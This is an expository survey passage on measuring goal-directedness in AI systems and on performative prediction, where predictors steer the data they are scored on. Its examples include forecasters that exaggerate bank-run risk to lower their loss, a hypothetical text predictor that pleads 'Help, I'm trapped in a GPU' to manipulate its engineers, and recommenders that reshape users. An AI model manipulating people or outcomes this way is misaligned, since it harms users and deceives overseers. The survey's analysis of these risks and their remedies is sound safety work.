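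The earlier toy model, which gave "lion" a probability of 0.7, shows how much the score depends on the choice of decision. Its ten sentences offered no clue, so "lion" was always the better guess. A product that always picks the more probable word gets the top score of 0.69 for matching the hidden word, even though it is right only 70% of the time. A product that draws words at random with the model's probabilities scores only 0.08.

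We can also treat the probability as the decision, with nine options from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the loss as the target. The model picks the best option and again gets the maximum score, which is now $\ln 9 = 2.20$. All three scores come from the same frozen function, so saying that a predictor "scores 0.08 for goal-directedness" means little without specifying the decision and the target.

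### Goals compared with rules

Beating chance is a low standard. The photograph sorter meets it for many targets, even though the nearest-centre rule already predicts all its outputs. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) sets a higher standard by comparing goals with rules. A *device* description gives the output for each input directly. An *agent* description gives a utility function and predicts the outputs that would score well on it, with some allowance for mistakes.

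They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and $M_d$ is the same average over the device descriptions. In the general version, shorter descriptions get more weight in both averages.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small maze with four coloured balloons. There was one agent description for each balloon. In the device descriptions, the next move depended on the last move and whatever was directly ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the negative logarithm of the probability of its path was 11.31 under the agent descriptions and 18.16 under the device descriptions. The difference of 6.85 makes the odds about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25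 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device.

The method classified the triangle as an agent even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach at all. Neither kind of description fitted random movement well, and the method gave a 92% probability that it came from a device.

The answer also depends on which agents the observer has in mind. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. It looked like an agent only if the observer assumed that agents could change their goals. Otherwise, it looked like a device.

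Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. They are more willing to see an agent in the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game go. The network can choose strong moves just by reacting to the position, without looking ahead. But describing how it reacts would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. On this test, a frozen network can count as an agent even if it does no planning.

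### Changing what actions do

Both methods judge a system by what it does, and a system can do the right thing by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any object could, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

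They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency in AI on this one.

Their mouse chooses to go left or right on ice. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and gives the mouse time to learn this. Choosing left now works better, so a mouse that wants the cheese will switch.

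The method can also distinguish means from ends. The experimenter can arrange for the mouse's position to no longer affect whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues think their test avoids two weaknesses of the comparison between agents and devices. First, if a system makes only one yes-or-no decision, a goal can't shorten the description of its behaviour, because "yes" is already as short as a description can be. Second, if we look only at what a system actually does, we may mistake a rock for an agent.

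MacDermott and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that somebody must mark which variables are "mechanisms", such as how slippery the ice is, before the test can be applied. The same mouse counts as an agent in a model with those marks but not in an equivalent model without them. They would also prefer a measure of degree to the test's yes-or-no answer. But they concede that the test has an advantage over MEG, because observing how a system responds to changes may reveal which goals hold under different conditions. They suggest that calculating MEG under such changes might combine both strengths.

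### How many rewards would a policy suit?

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) look for a measure that is easier to calculate for large systems. They compare two ways of producing a policy. The first is to pick a policy at random. The second is to pick a reward at random and then find a policy that is good at getting it. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability of producing it in the second way divided by the probability of producing it in the first.

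For example, suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, A and B, each with its own reward, and at every step it either stays or changes rooms. It has four policies: always stay, always change, go to A and remain there, and go to B and remain there. Picking a policy at random gives each a probability of 1/4. If each room's reward is random instead, the best policy is to go to the better room and remain there, so the last two policies each have probability 1/2 and the others have probability 0. Going to a particular room and remaining there therefore scores 2, and always changing rooms scores 0.

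Nobody can list all the rewards in a realistic case, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate how a policy was produced. If the classifier gives an 80% probability that the policy came from a reward, the score is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. They also compare rewards spread over many situations with *sparse* rewards, which are confined to a few. A policy that does well with a sparse reward should have to look further ahead.

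To test the idea on a language model, the researchers trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B further on maths problems. The loss covered every token (a word or piece of a word) for some copies, and only one or ten random tokens per text for others. A classifier that read the models' internal activity learned to tell sparse training from dense training. It also correctly ranked models trained on a different set of maths problems from sparsest to densest, with one token first, then ten, then all.

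This is evidence that a model's internal activity reflects how dense its loss was. We could treat the result as a measure of goals only if we also knew that sparse training produces models with goals. Xu and Rivera's results from a simulated taxi game are discouraging on this point. They altered 70 to 80 of the actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and their classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the working ones.

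### Before and after training stops

These tests mostly come with examples about mice, mazes and games, but we can extend them to unsupervised learners.

| Test | Training procedure | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | Top score for lowering the loss | Positive score for a target it hits more often than chance |
| Orseau and colleagues | On the borderline for k-means | Device for the photograph sorter, unclear for a large text predictor |
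| Kenton and colleagues | Agent for gradient descent, but not for k-means on its own | Generally not an agent |
| Xu and Rivera | No verdict | Probably a low score for a text predictor |

We can apply MEG to gradient descent by treating each step as a decision to raise or lower the parameter $s$, with the loss after the step as the target. With small enough steps, gradient descent always moves $s$ in the direction that lowers the loss, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69 per step. The programming mistake that shrinks every parameter would score equally well for the target "parameters close to zero", so we can't use the top score to decide whether a falling quantity deserves to be called a goal.

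The rule for k-means is about as short as the goal, so k-means is a borderline case, like the thermostat. The finished sorter is simpler still. It puts photographs with a brightness below 5.5 in one group and the rest in the other, and stating a goal can't shorten that description.

A large text predictor is harder to classify. Like AlphaGo's network, it contains a huge list of numbers, and the agent description, "it wants to match the next word", is short. An observer can work out which moves would win at go using only the rules and a lot of computing time, but working out which word would match requires knowing what people tend to write, which is most of what the model's numbers encode. The agent description is much shorter if we assume the observer already knows this, but it loses most of this advantage if it has to include that knowledge.

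Kenton and colleagues say that the process of training a system by reinforcement learning counts as an agent, but that the frozen policy generally doesn't. Similarly, they say a thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

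The same reasoning applies to the lion-and-cheetah model. If someone reversed the check, so that "lion" counted as correct when the hidden word was "cheetah" and vice versa, further training would adapt the model to the reversal just as it would to a savanna full of cheetahs, while the frozen model wouldn't change. A large language model could complicate this, because it might change its answers if the prompt described the reversal, even with its parameters unchanged.

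K-means fails the test even while it runs, because it would not respond if its loss changed. If the loss became the sum of the plain distances instead of the squared ones, the best centre for three photographs with brightnesses 8, 9 and 13 would be 9, which gives a total of 5. K-means would still put the centre at the average, 10, for a total of 6, until somebody rewrote it. Gradient descent also lowers a loss, but it would follow the slope of the new one.

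In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) also separate systems that follow fixed rules from systems whose own activity changes their rules, and argue that only the second kind could have agency. A model with frozen parameters seems to fail this condition, and a model in training seems to meet it. But the condition is necessary, not sufficient, so meeting it doesn't show that a model in training is an agent.

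The measure that Xu and Rivera propose applies to policies, so it can't be used to assess the procedure that produces them. In a section they label as speculation, they suggest that training on text is like a very dense reward, because it constantly corrects the model towards particular words. They hope that such a model could understand instructions without being goal-directed. That would be good for safety, but their hope is based on the model's training objective, and CoinRun is a reason to check the model itself.

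### Goals out of reach

Rajcic and Søgaard raise several objections to measures of this kind, and to MEG in particular. They first consider a grid without cheese, where every policy is equally successful, so nobody can distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering about. The same problem arises if the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it turns, since even for a mouse that wanted to reach the black hole, no direction would be better than another.

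MEG is 0 in both cases, which seems right for a mouse that doesn't care about cheese. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest possible score in these cases, so a mouse that badly wanted cheese would score 0 too.

They are right about the number, but MacDermott and colleagues have a good answer, which is that MEG measures how much evidence a set of variables provides for a goal, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the goal is missing. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese, an experimenter can put it in a grid that has some. Similarly, the text predictor's score of 0 for the number of lions in the savanna can't show that it is indifferent to lions, because we know the score will be 0 before we look at the predictor.

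A related difficulty is that a system may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention one proposed solution, which is to measure the system's abilities in controlled conditions, calculate the best it could achieve with them, and compare that with what it actually achieves.

### How finely to describe the goal

We can ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or save it for later. For Rajcic and Søgaard, these questions raise the same problem as the tennis player who wins in under an hour, because we can always ask another question of this kind.

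An experimenter can rule out some candidate goals. If the mouse ignores cheddar and runs to mozzarella, its goal is not "any cheese". MEG did this automatically in the grid beside the cliff, where a narrow set of goal squares scored higher than the wide set the policy was officially pursuing.

However, we can't use MEG to decide when to stop adding detail to a goal. Take the mouse that always reaches the cheese on the left but succeeds only 60% of the time on the right. If the target is cheese, the mouse's score is 0.19. The score rises to 0.36 if the target distinguishes cheese on the left from cheese on the right and the utility function values the left much more. The higher score could reflect a preference for the left or a bad right eye.

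A more detailed target cannot lower the best score, because the observer can choose a utility function that ignores the added detail. With enough detail, the target records the behaviour itself, and every deterministic system gets the top score. MEG therefore needs an external limit on detail, such as a penalty for complicated utility functions or a target chosen before the behaviour is observed.

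Two descriptions of a text predictor's goal, "to match the hidden word" and "to match the hidden word in English texts written before 2020", could predict its behaviour equally well on a test set that contains only such texts. Testing the predictor on newer texts or texts in other languages would distinguish the two descriptions, although it might do worse on those texts only because they are unfamiliar.

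### More than one agent

Rajcic and Søgaard show that when two mice in the grid compete for the cheese, what each mouse should do depends on the rule the other follows. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the other can't choose well without knowing which. Methods from game theory can handle such cases by looking for an equilibrium, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

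This is a serious practical limit for systems that deal with people or other programs, though there are ways to reduce it. If one mouse has fixed habits, the observer can treat it as part of the other mouse's surroundings and calculate MEG as before. Kenton and colleagues' method allows for several agents from the start, but it is guaranteed to give a correct result only if every agent responds in the best possible way to every change.

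The objection doesn't apply to most unsupervised learners, because they have no competitor. It does apply to a generative adversarial network, where the generator's best move depends on what the discriminator has learned. If we hold the discriminator fixed, we can calculate how well the goal of fooling it predicts the generator's next step, but the result is out of date as soon as the discriminator trains again.

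### Does the observer decide the score?

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any such score is objective. Kagan and colleagues find this sort of view unattractive because it treats agency as dependent on a perspective rather than as an objective feature of the system.

People who disagree about goals will still calculate the same MEG if they choose the same decision and target. With left or right as the decision and cheese as the target, MEG is 0.19 for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. Someone who chooses another target will get another number, and both can be correct. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools, provided that people state their assumptions clearly and apply the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. That fits MacDermott and colleagues' description of MEG as evidence that depends on the chosen variables.

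Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. An observer could record whether a system persists or follows norms without deciding what its goal is. They acknowledge that this approach too faces a convincing objection, because the way people use AI systems keeps changing and a simulation built now may not resemble later use.

### Reading the task from the weights

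Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether looking inside a system can reveal its goal when its behaviour is ambiguous. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two easy tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. They then trained another program to identify which task a network had learned from its parameters, also called its weights. Neither a simple linear program nor a more flexible one did better than chance.

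They explain this by saying that very different weights can produce the same result. For example, reordering the units in the middle layer of a network changes the list of weights but not the output, and a layer of ten units has more than three and a half million orderings. In a linear network, doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the next also leaves the output unchanged.

The failure could also be due to the programs that tried to read the weights. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this possibility, but they put more emphasis on the failure of both kinds of program. Still, a thousand examples may be too few to learn which differences between networks matter and which are only reorderings. If the two tasks require different answers for some points, an observer could run each network on those points and see which answers it gives. Xu and Rivera's classifier had some success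 with a model's internal activity, which is easier to compare between copies of one model than raw weights are between separately trained networks.

Another problem with counting this experiment against goals is that the programs failed to read the task each network was trained on, which is not necessarily a goal. A small network that separates two clouds of points may have no goal to find. To test whether goals are readable, researchers would need systems for which they already had other evidence of a goal.

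They would also need to show that the inner state has an effect. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal. A thermostat should pass such a test, because turning its dial changes the temperature it maintains. Moving one of the photograph sorter's centres after training changes only which group some photographs go into.

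## Checking whether the system gains by changing its own data

A program can lower its loss by predicting its data better or by making the data easier to predict. For example, a program that predicts which articles a news site's readers will click could learn their tastes, or it could drive away the readers whose tastes are hardest to predict. The photograph sorter can only do the first, because nothing it does changes the photographs.

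If a program did steer its data in this way, we could predict something from "its goal is a low loss" that we couldn't predict from "it learns". Such steering requires *feedback through the world*, meaning that the program's outputs change the inputs it later receives or the outcomes that determine its score. It also requires something in the program's training that favours outputs because of those changes.

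### Butlin's criterion

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) builds both conditions into a definition of agency. He argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and that supervised learning doesn't.

Butlin starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, under which a bird that learns to eat red pellets is an agent. Some state of the bird's visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets, and because of this correlation, learning connects the state to pecking. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the label "panda". Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin compares it to a heart, which has a function but isn't an agent.

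The label that AlexNet gives one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Even if it did, training couldn't reinforce the effect, because it compares each label only with the correct label for the same picture. In a game, a move changes the next position, and reinforcement learning gives moves credit for what they lead to.

We can follow that credit in Q-learning, a common method. Suppose a program can end a game with 1 point, or open a door for no points and find 10 points in the next room. For each action, it stores an estimate of the total reward to come, starting at zero. In the simplest version, after each action it replaces that action's estimate with the reward just received plus 0.9 times the best estimate for the new situation. Once it has taken the 10 points, the estimate for taking them is 10. The next time it opens the door, the estimate for opening becomes $0 + 0.9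 \times 10 = 9$, which is more than the 1 point for stopping, so from then on it opens the door because of what it can do afterwards.

Butlin calls this *instrumental* behaviour. On his account, a system is an agent if it learned some of its outputs through a process that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and that works to increase a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes. He holds that all such agents, and only they, have goals. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally doesn't qualify, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation the program faces next.

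Kenton and colleagues generally deny that a frozen policy is an agent, since it can't adapt when its actions have new effects. Butlin counts it as one because he looks at how the policy came to choose its outputs. Engineers could record everything a game-playing program does and train a copy on the recordings by supervised learning. The copy would make the same moves, but Butlin holds that it wouldn't be an agent, which is an awkward consequence of his view.

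As with the three identical lion-and-cheetah models, no test of behaviour could tell the two programs apart, so the distinction is no use to anyone who talks about goals to predict behaviour. Butlin instead wants to say what standards a system's activity is subject to, and he notes that people use "goal" in several ways. For prediction, it is more helpful to apply his criterion to training and ask whether anything in it favoured outputs for their later effects. In a later article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin also describes a more demanding form of agency. He argues that programs that use a model of their environment to search ahead may be capable of acting for reasons.

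### Unsupervised learners that influence their own inputs

Butlin mostly doesn't discuss unsupervised learning, but his two conditions are easy to apply to it. Like the finished photograph sorter, k-means fails the first condition because its groups don't affect the data. Some other methods meet the first condition but fail the second.

In a generative adversarial network, the generator's outputs affect its own later training, because the discriminator trains on them. A generator that withheld its most convincing outputs might slow the discriminator's learning. Ordinary training doesn't reward this, because each update follows the downward slope of the generator's loss against the current discriminator.

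BYOL is a more striking case, because its target network slowly follows the online network, so the online network influences what it will later have to predict. Gradient descent treats the target's current output as fixed, so it doesn't reward changes that make future targets easier to predict. If engineers instead trained many copies and kept those with the lowest loss a few thousand steps later, they would favour any copy that had learned the useless solution of representing every image the same way. BYOL may therefore depend on a training method that doesn't exploit this feedback.

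Language models come closest to gaining by changing their own data. During training, the model is given existing text, and its predictions don't affect which passage comes next. When a finished model writes, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Choosing a word for the sake of later words might then be useful, but Butlin points out that a base model, trained only to predict text, never had the chance to learn this. He accepts that such a model may look ahead. For instance, to choose between "a" and "an" after "I bought", it needs some expectation about the noun. In his view, looking ahead only to predict the next word isn't agency.

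Further training can change this. If a company rewards whole answers, an early word can earn credit for what it makes possible later. Some models also influence their own training data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes "self-evolving" language models, where the current model guides the creation and selection of the text for its next round of training. Whether such a model also comes to favour outputs because of their effect on its future data depends on how training uses the results. A much smaller example can show why.

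### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

A program publishes the probability of a bank run, in which worried customers all withdraw their money at once. If it publishes a figure above 70%, customers panic and the probability of a run is 90%. Otherwise, the probability is 50%.

Forecasts of 50% and 90% both come true on average. Their expected losses, using the same logarithmic loss as the lion-and-cheetah model, are very different:

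$$-\ln 0.5 = 0.69, \qquad -(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.33.$$

The forecast of 90% does better because it makes the outcome more certain.

Suppose the engineers train the program by gradient descent on what happened after its forecasts. The slope of the loss is the forecast minus the frequency of runs. At a forecast of 60%, runs happen half the time, so the slope is 0.1 and training lowers the forecast towards 50%. At 80%, runs happen 90% of the time, so training raises the forecast towards 90%. The program therefore settles at 50% if it starts below 70%, and at 90% if it starts above. Both forecasts are accurate, but the loss at 90% is less than half the loss at 50%. Training doesn't move the program from 50% to 90% because the slope is calculated with the outcome held fixed, which leaves out the forecast's effect on the outcome.

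Suppose the engineers run many copies of the program at similar banks, each with a different forecast, and keep the copies with the lowest loss. The copy with the lowest loss announces 90%. A copy that announces 71% would have a loss of 0.43, which is also lower than the loss for the accurate forecast of 50%, even though it causes a panic and badly underestimates the result.

Both methods use the same loss, but only the engineers who choose by results end up with a program that causes panics. Saying "its goal is a low loss" doesn't distinguish the two programs unless we also say whether the loss is measured on the outcomes that occurred or on the outcomes each forecast would bring about.

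An audit of accuracy might miss the difference. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. In the bank example, an auditor who sees that 90% of the forecast runs took place would find nothing wrong. The auditor would learn more by restarting the program at 50% and seeing whether it moves to 90%.

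### Retraining and the loss it leads to

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed the general theory of such cases. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using the model, the *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

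$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data this model produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as judging a model in hindsight, and optimality as comparing it with what would have happened under other models. In the bank example, 50% and 90% are both stable, but only 90% is optimal.

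Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.7 when the forecast is 0.5, and it rises by 0.02 for every 0.1 the forecast rises. If engineers repeatedly retrain the program on the latest results, its forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.74 and 0.748, and settles at 0.75. This forecast is stable because it makes the chance of heads 0.75. Its average squared error is 0.188. A forecast of 0.83 would have a slightly lower error, 0.183, although the chance of heads would then be only 0.77.

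The gap is small because the forecast has little influence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is strongly convex and smooth enough and the data don't change too much when the model changes. Under similar conditions, all stable and optimal models are close together.

When predictions have more influence, methods that look for stable points can converge to the *highest* performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives conditions under which this happens. For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 when the forecast is 0.5, and rises by 0.08 for each 0.1 that the forecast rises. A program that starts at 0.6 and keeps updating its forecast to match the resulting chance of heads moves to 0.58, then 0.564, and approaches 0.5, where its average squared error is 0.25. No other forecast has a higher error. If the program had forecast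 heads with certainty, heads would have come up 90% of the time and the error would have been 0.10.

Each round of retraining picks the forecast with the lowest loss on the latest data, but it also makes the coin harder to predict. The program is therefore clearly not trying to make its data predictable.

### When the honest forecast doesn't score best

The program that chose 90% in the bank example reported its true belief. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forecaster who aims for the best score usually won't do this when the report can affect the outcome. A *proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports their true belief, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. The logarithmic loss used to train language models is an example, with its sign reversed.

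In their own bank example, customers react gradually. If a newspaper's AI announces a probability $p$, the actual probability of a run is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, because announcing any of them makes the actual chance of a run match the forecast. The logarithmic loss is 0.33 at both 10% and 90%, but it is lowest, at 0.25, when the AI announces about 97%, which makes the actual chance about 94%. An AI that chose its forecasts to minimize this loss would therefore exaggerate the risk, and it would almost certainly cause a run at a bank that would probably have avoided one if the AI had honestly forecast 10%.

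Exaggerating lowers the loss because a small inaccuracy adds very little to it. If the AI announces a 91% chance of a run instead of 90%, the actual chance rises to 90.6%. The gap between 91% and 90.6% adds about 0.0001 to the loss, while the greater certainty of a run reduces it by about 0.014.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts to a forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close to honest as they like, but they show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. By contrast, repeated retraining, repeated gradient descent and prediction markets all lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. So it may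 be safer to train a forecaster on outcomes as they come than to optimize it for the best possible score.

### Text predictors that manipulate

In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, a post labelled "brainstorming", Byrnes (2019) asks whether a program that only fills in missing text could start choosing answers for their effects. In the post's example, engineers ask the program to complete "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ...", and then give it journal articles about whatever material it names. Articles about pyrite tend to be weird and confusing, while those about hematite are clear. Byrnes suggests the program might name hematite because it expects the articles to be easier to predict.

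Whether the system favors an answer that makes its later data easier to predict depends on how it picks the answer. Suppose it gives pyrite a probability of 60% and hematite 40%, and expects the answer to be followed by one of 100 equally likely articles about pyrite or one of 10 about hematite. Each combination of answer and article then has a probability of 0.6% for pyrite and 4% for hematite. If the system picks the most probable combination and gives the answer it contains, it always says hematite. If it draws the answer at random from its probabilities, it says pyrite 60% of the time. In the comments, a reader called interstice recommends drawing at random for this reason.

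interstice also thinks that gradient descent would discourage more elaborate manipulation. Byrnes imagines a program that writes "Help, I'm trapped in a GPU" in the middle of a news report, so that a worried engineer will feed it nothing but zeros. Suppose the plea adds 10 to the loss when the program writes it, and the zeros then save 1 per word for 1,000 words. The program would gain 990 overall. But gradient descent compares each prediction with the word that actually came next, and at that point the plea was simply wrong. Each training step makes it less likely.

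Byrnes accepts that training doesn't reward manipulation itself, but thinks it might reward the ingredients. To predict the next word well, a program has to identify the kind of text and where it is going. If it then learns that a likely answer leads to an unlikely sequel, it should raise the probability it assigns to the sequel. It might instead lower the probability it assigns to the answer, a mistake people often make too. It would then be choosing its answer partly by what follows.

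This could happen, but it is less worrying than the case of the bank forecaster, which engineers select by results. A mistake in reasoning would bias some answers, though Byrnes himself expects the program to reason correctly more often than chance. Even if the mistake produced easier data, training would not strengthen it for that reason.

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) raises the same worry about a very powerful prediction machine. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) replies that machine-learning programs have no special awareness of themselves. According to this reply, the machine would treat any data about its own past predictions like other data, and it couldn't have access to a prediction before making it.

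Demski answers that self-fulfilling predictions can develop without self-awareness. Suppose a man often asks the machine to predict what he will do, and tends to do what it predicts. His behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make him more regular still. The self-fulfilling predictions arise from this interaction, even though no part of the learning algorithm searches for them.

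In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy describes a simple case in which A happens 99% of the time when the machine predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. The machine doesn't account for its own influence on the outcome, and it predicts A as often as A appears in its training data. If it starts by predicting A 50% of the time, each round of retraining multiplies that share by 0.99. After 100 rounds, it predicts A only 18% of the time, and eventually it always predicts B.

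Retraining produced the drift by copying frequencies, just as it drove the coin in the other direction, though an observer might conclude that the machine had worked out how to make the world predictable. So a predictor's data becoming easier to predict isn't enough to show that anything selected for easier data.

Lukas Finnveden argued in the same thread that engineers could move beyond ordinary supervised learning without noticing. While a predictor is trained on a fixed set of past cases, its predictions can't affect the answers. But if engineers have it predict the future and score it afterwards, its outputs become more like actions. He expects that a training method that tries changes until something works would end up searching for self-fulfilling predictions. John_Maxwell answered that he had ordinary supervised training in mind, and Finnveden agreed that this explained much of their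 disagreement.

### Which training methods exploit the opportunity?

Within a year, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested some of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They built small problems in which a program could improve its score by changing its own data, although its designers didn't want it to. They call such an incentive *hidden* from a program that wouldn't learn to exploit it even with unlimited training, and *revealed* to one that would.

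In one problem, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero. Suppose each has a variance of 1. The intended answer is zero for both, which gives an average total squared error of 2. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If the program always predicts zero for the first number and 0.51 for the second, the average total squared error falls to $0 + 1 + 0.26 = 1.26$.

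The other problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. Training uses only the current reward, so the program should learn to defect. If it learns to cooperate, some part of the training has let later rewards influence what it learns.

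Programs with ordinary training almost never exploited either opportunity. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but programs in large populations often exploited the opportunity, and they did so more often as populations grew or replacement became more frequent. These results fit the bank example, in which the engineers kept the best copies and ended up with the forecast that caused a panic.

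A program can also learn to cooperate without looking further ahead. Q-learning, which the researchers set to ignore future rewards, did so in 10 of 30 runs, though only after they had arranged the starting conditions to make this possible. A program that usually repeats its last move mostly compares cooperating after cooperating, worth 0, with defecting after defecting, worth −0.5. It can therefore fail to learn that defecting always earns more in the current round. Here, too, a program behaved as if it valued the future when it had only learned a correlation.

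The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Every program changed its readers somewhat, because the simulation made that unavoidable. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only in programs that were right more than 60% of the time. Among less accurate programs, those with population-based training changed readers less than the others did.

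Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each copy to a different environment at every step. If a copy makes its environment easier, the next copy placed there benefits instead. Context swapping reduced bad behaviour almost to the ordinary level in the two small problems, but it didn't noticeably reduce the changes in readers on the simulated news site. The researchers think the method is unsuitable there because the groups of readers become less alike, and a program that suits one group may not suit another.

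These experiments used tiny programs and are six years old, so they are weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in a large system. Their main lesson is that the way people choose between versions of a system needs checking too. A company that tries five versions of a recommendation program for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks is doing something like population-based training by hand. Even if each version learned only to predict clicks, the company could end up with the one that changed its users most.

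Later research has mostly taken a different direction. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, work on performative prediction has largely focused on how well models predict and whether retraining converges. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data they bring about. By that standard, a program that makes its users predictable may count as a success.

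*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. Suppose an app's existing users come to behave as it predicts, while people who have never used it don't. The app's accuracy on its users then becomes a poorer guide to its accuracy on anyone else. A program that steered its data to lower its loss might therefore learn less, so evidence of steering would support the claim that its goal is a low loss but count against the claim that its goal is to learn.

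### Predictors without goals

Some researchers hope to build very capable predictors that don't pursue goals, so that people could use their answers without first giving the predictors the right values. Oesterheld and colleagues call this *oracle AI*. Bengio and colleagues' "Scientist AI" (2025) is a prominent recent proposal for such a predictor. Any such design needs some way to keep the system from steering the events it predicts.

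The simplest approach is to cut the feedback between the system's answers and its training. Byrnes suggests fixing all the training data in advance, or restoring the network to its earlier state between an answer and any data that depend on it. Engineers could also train the program in complete isolation and let people question it only afterwards. Cutting the feedback has a drawback in the solar cell example, where the engineers wanted the program to read more about the material it had named.

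Another way is to ask questions whose answers don't depend on the prediction. Byrnes would ask how people would be most likely to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease if there were no advanced AI in the world. For the bank, the question would be "How likely is a run if nobody sees this forecast?" Engineers could train the program to answer that by keeping some forecasts secret and scoring only those. A secret forecast can't start a panic, so runs would follow half the time, and even a program that starts at 90% would move to 50%. Choosing the copies with the lowest loss would also favour 50%, since no copy could affect the outcomes that determine its score.

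A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that useful predictions should stay true after people hear them. A traffic forecast that is right only if no driver reads it isn't much help to drivers. Sometimes influence is the purpose of a prediction. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that prevents collisions by warning drivers about them. Byrnes replies that a program that chooses its answers for their effects is an agent, even if its only goal is to answer the question. People would then have to make sure it understands that goal as they meant it, which is the problem the design was supposed to avoid.

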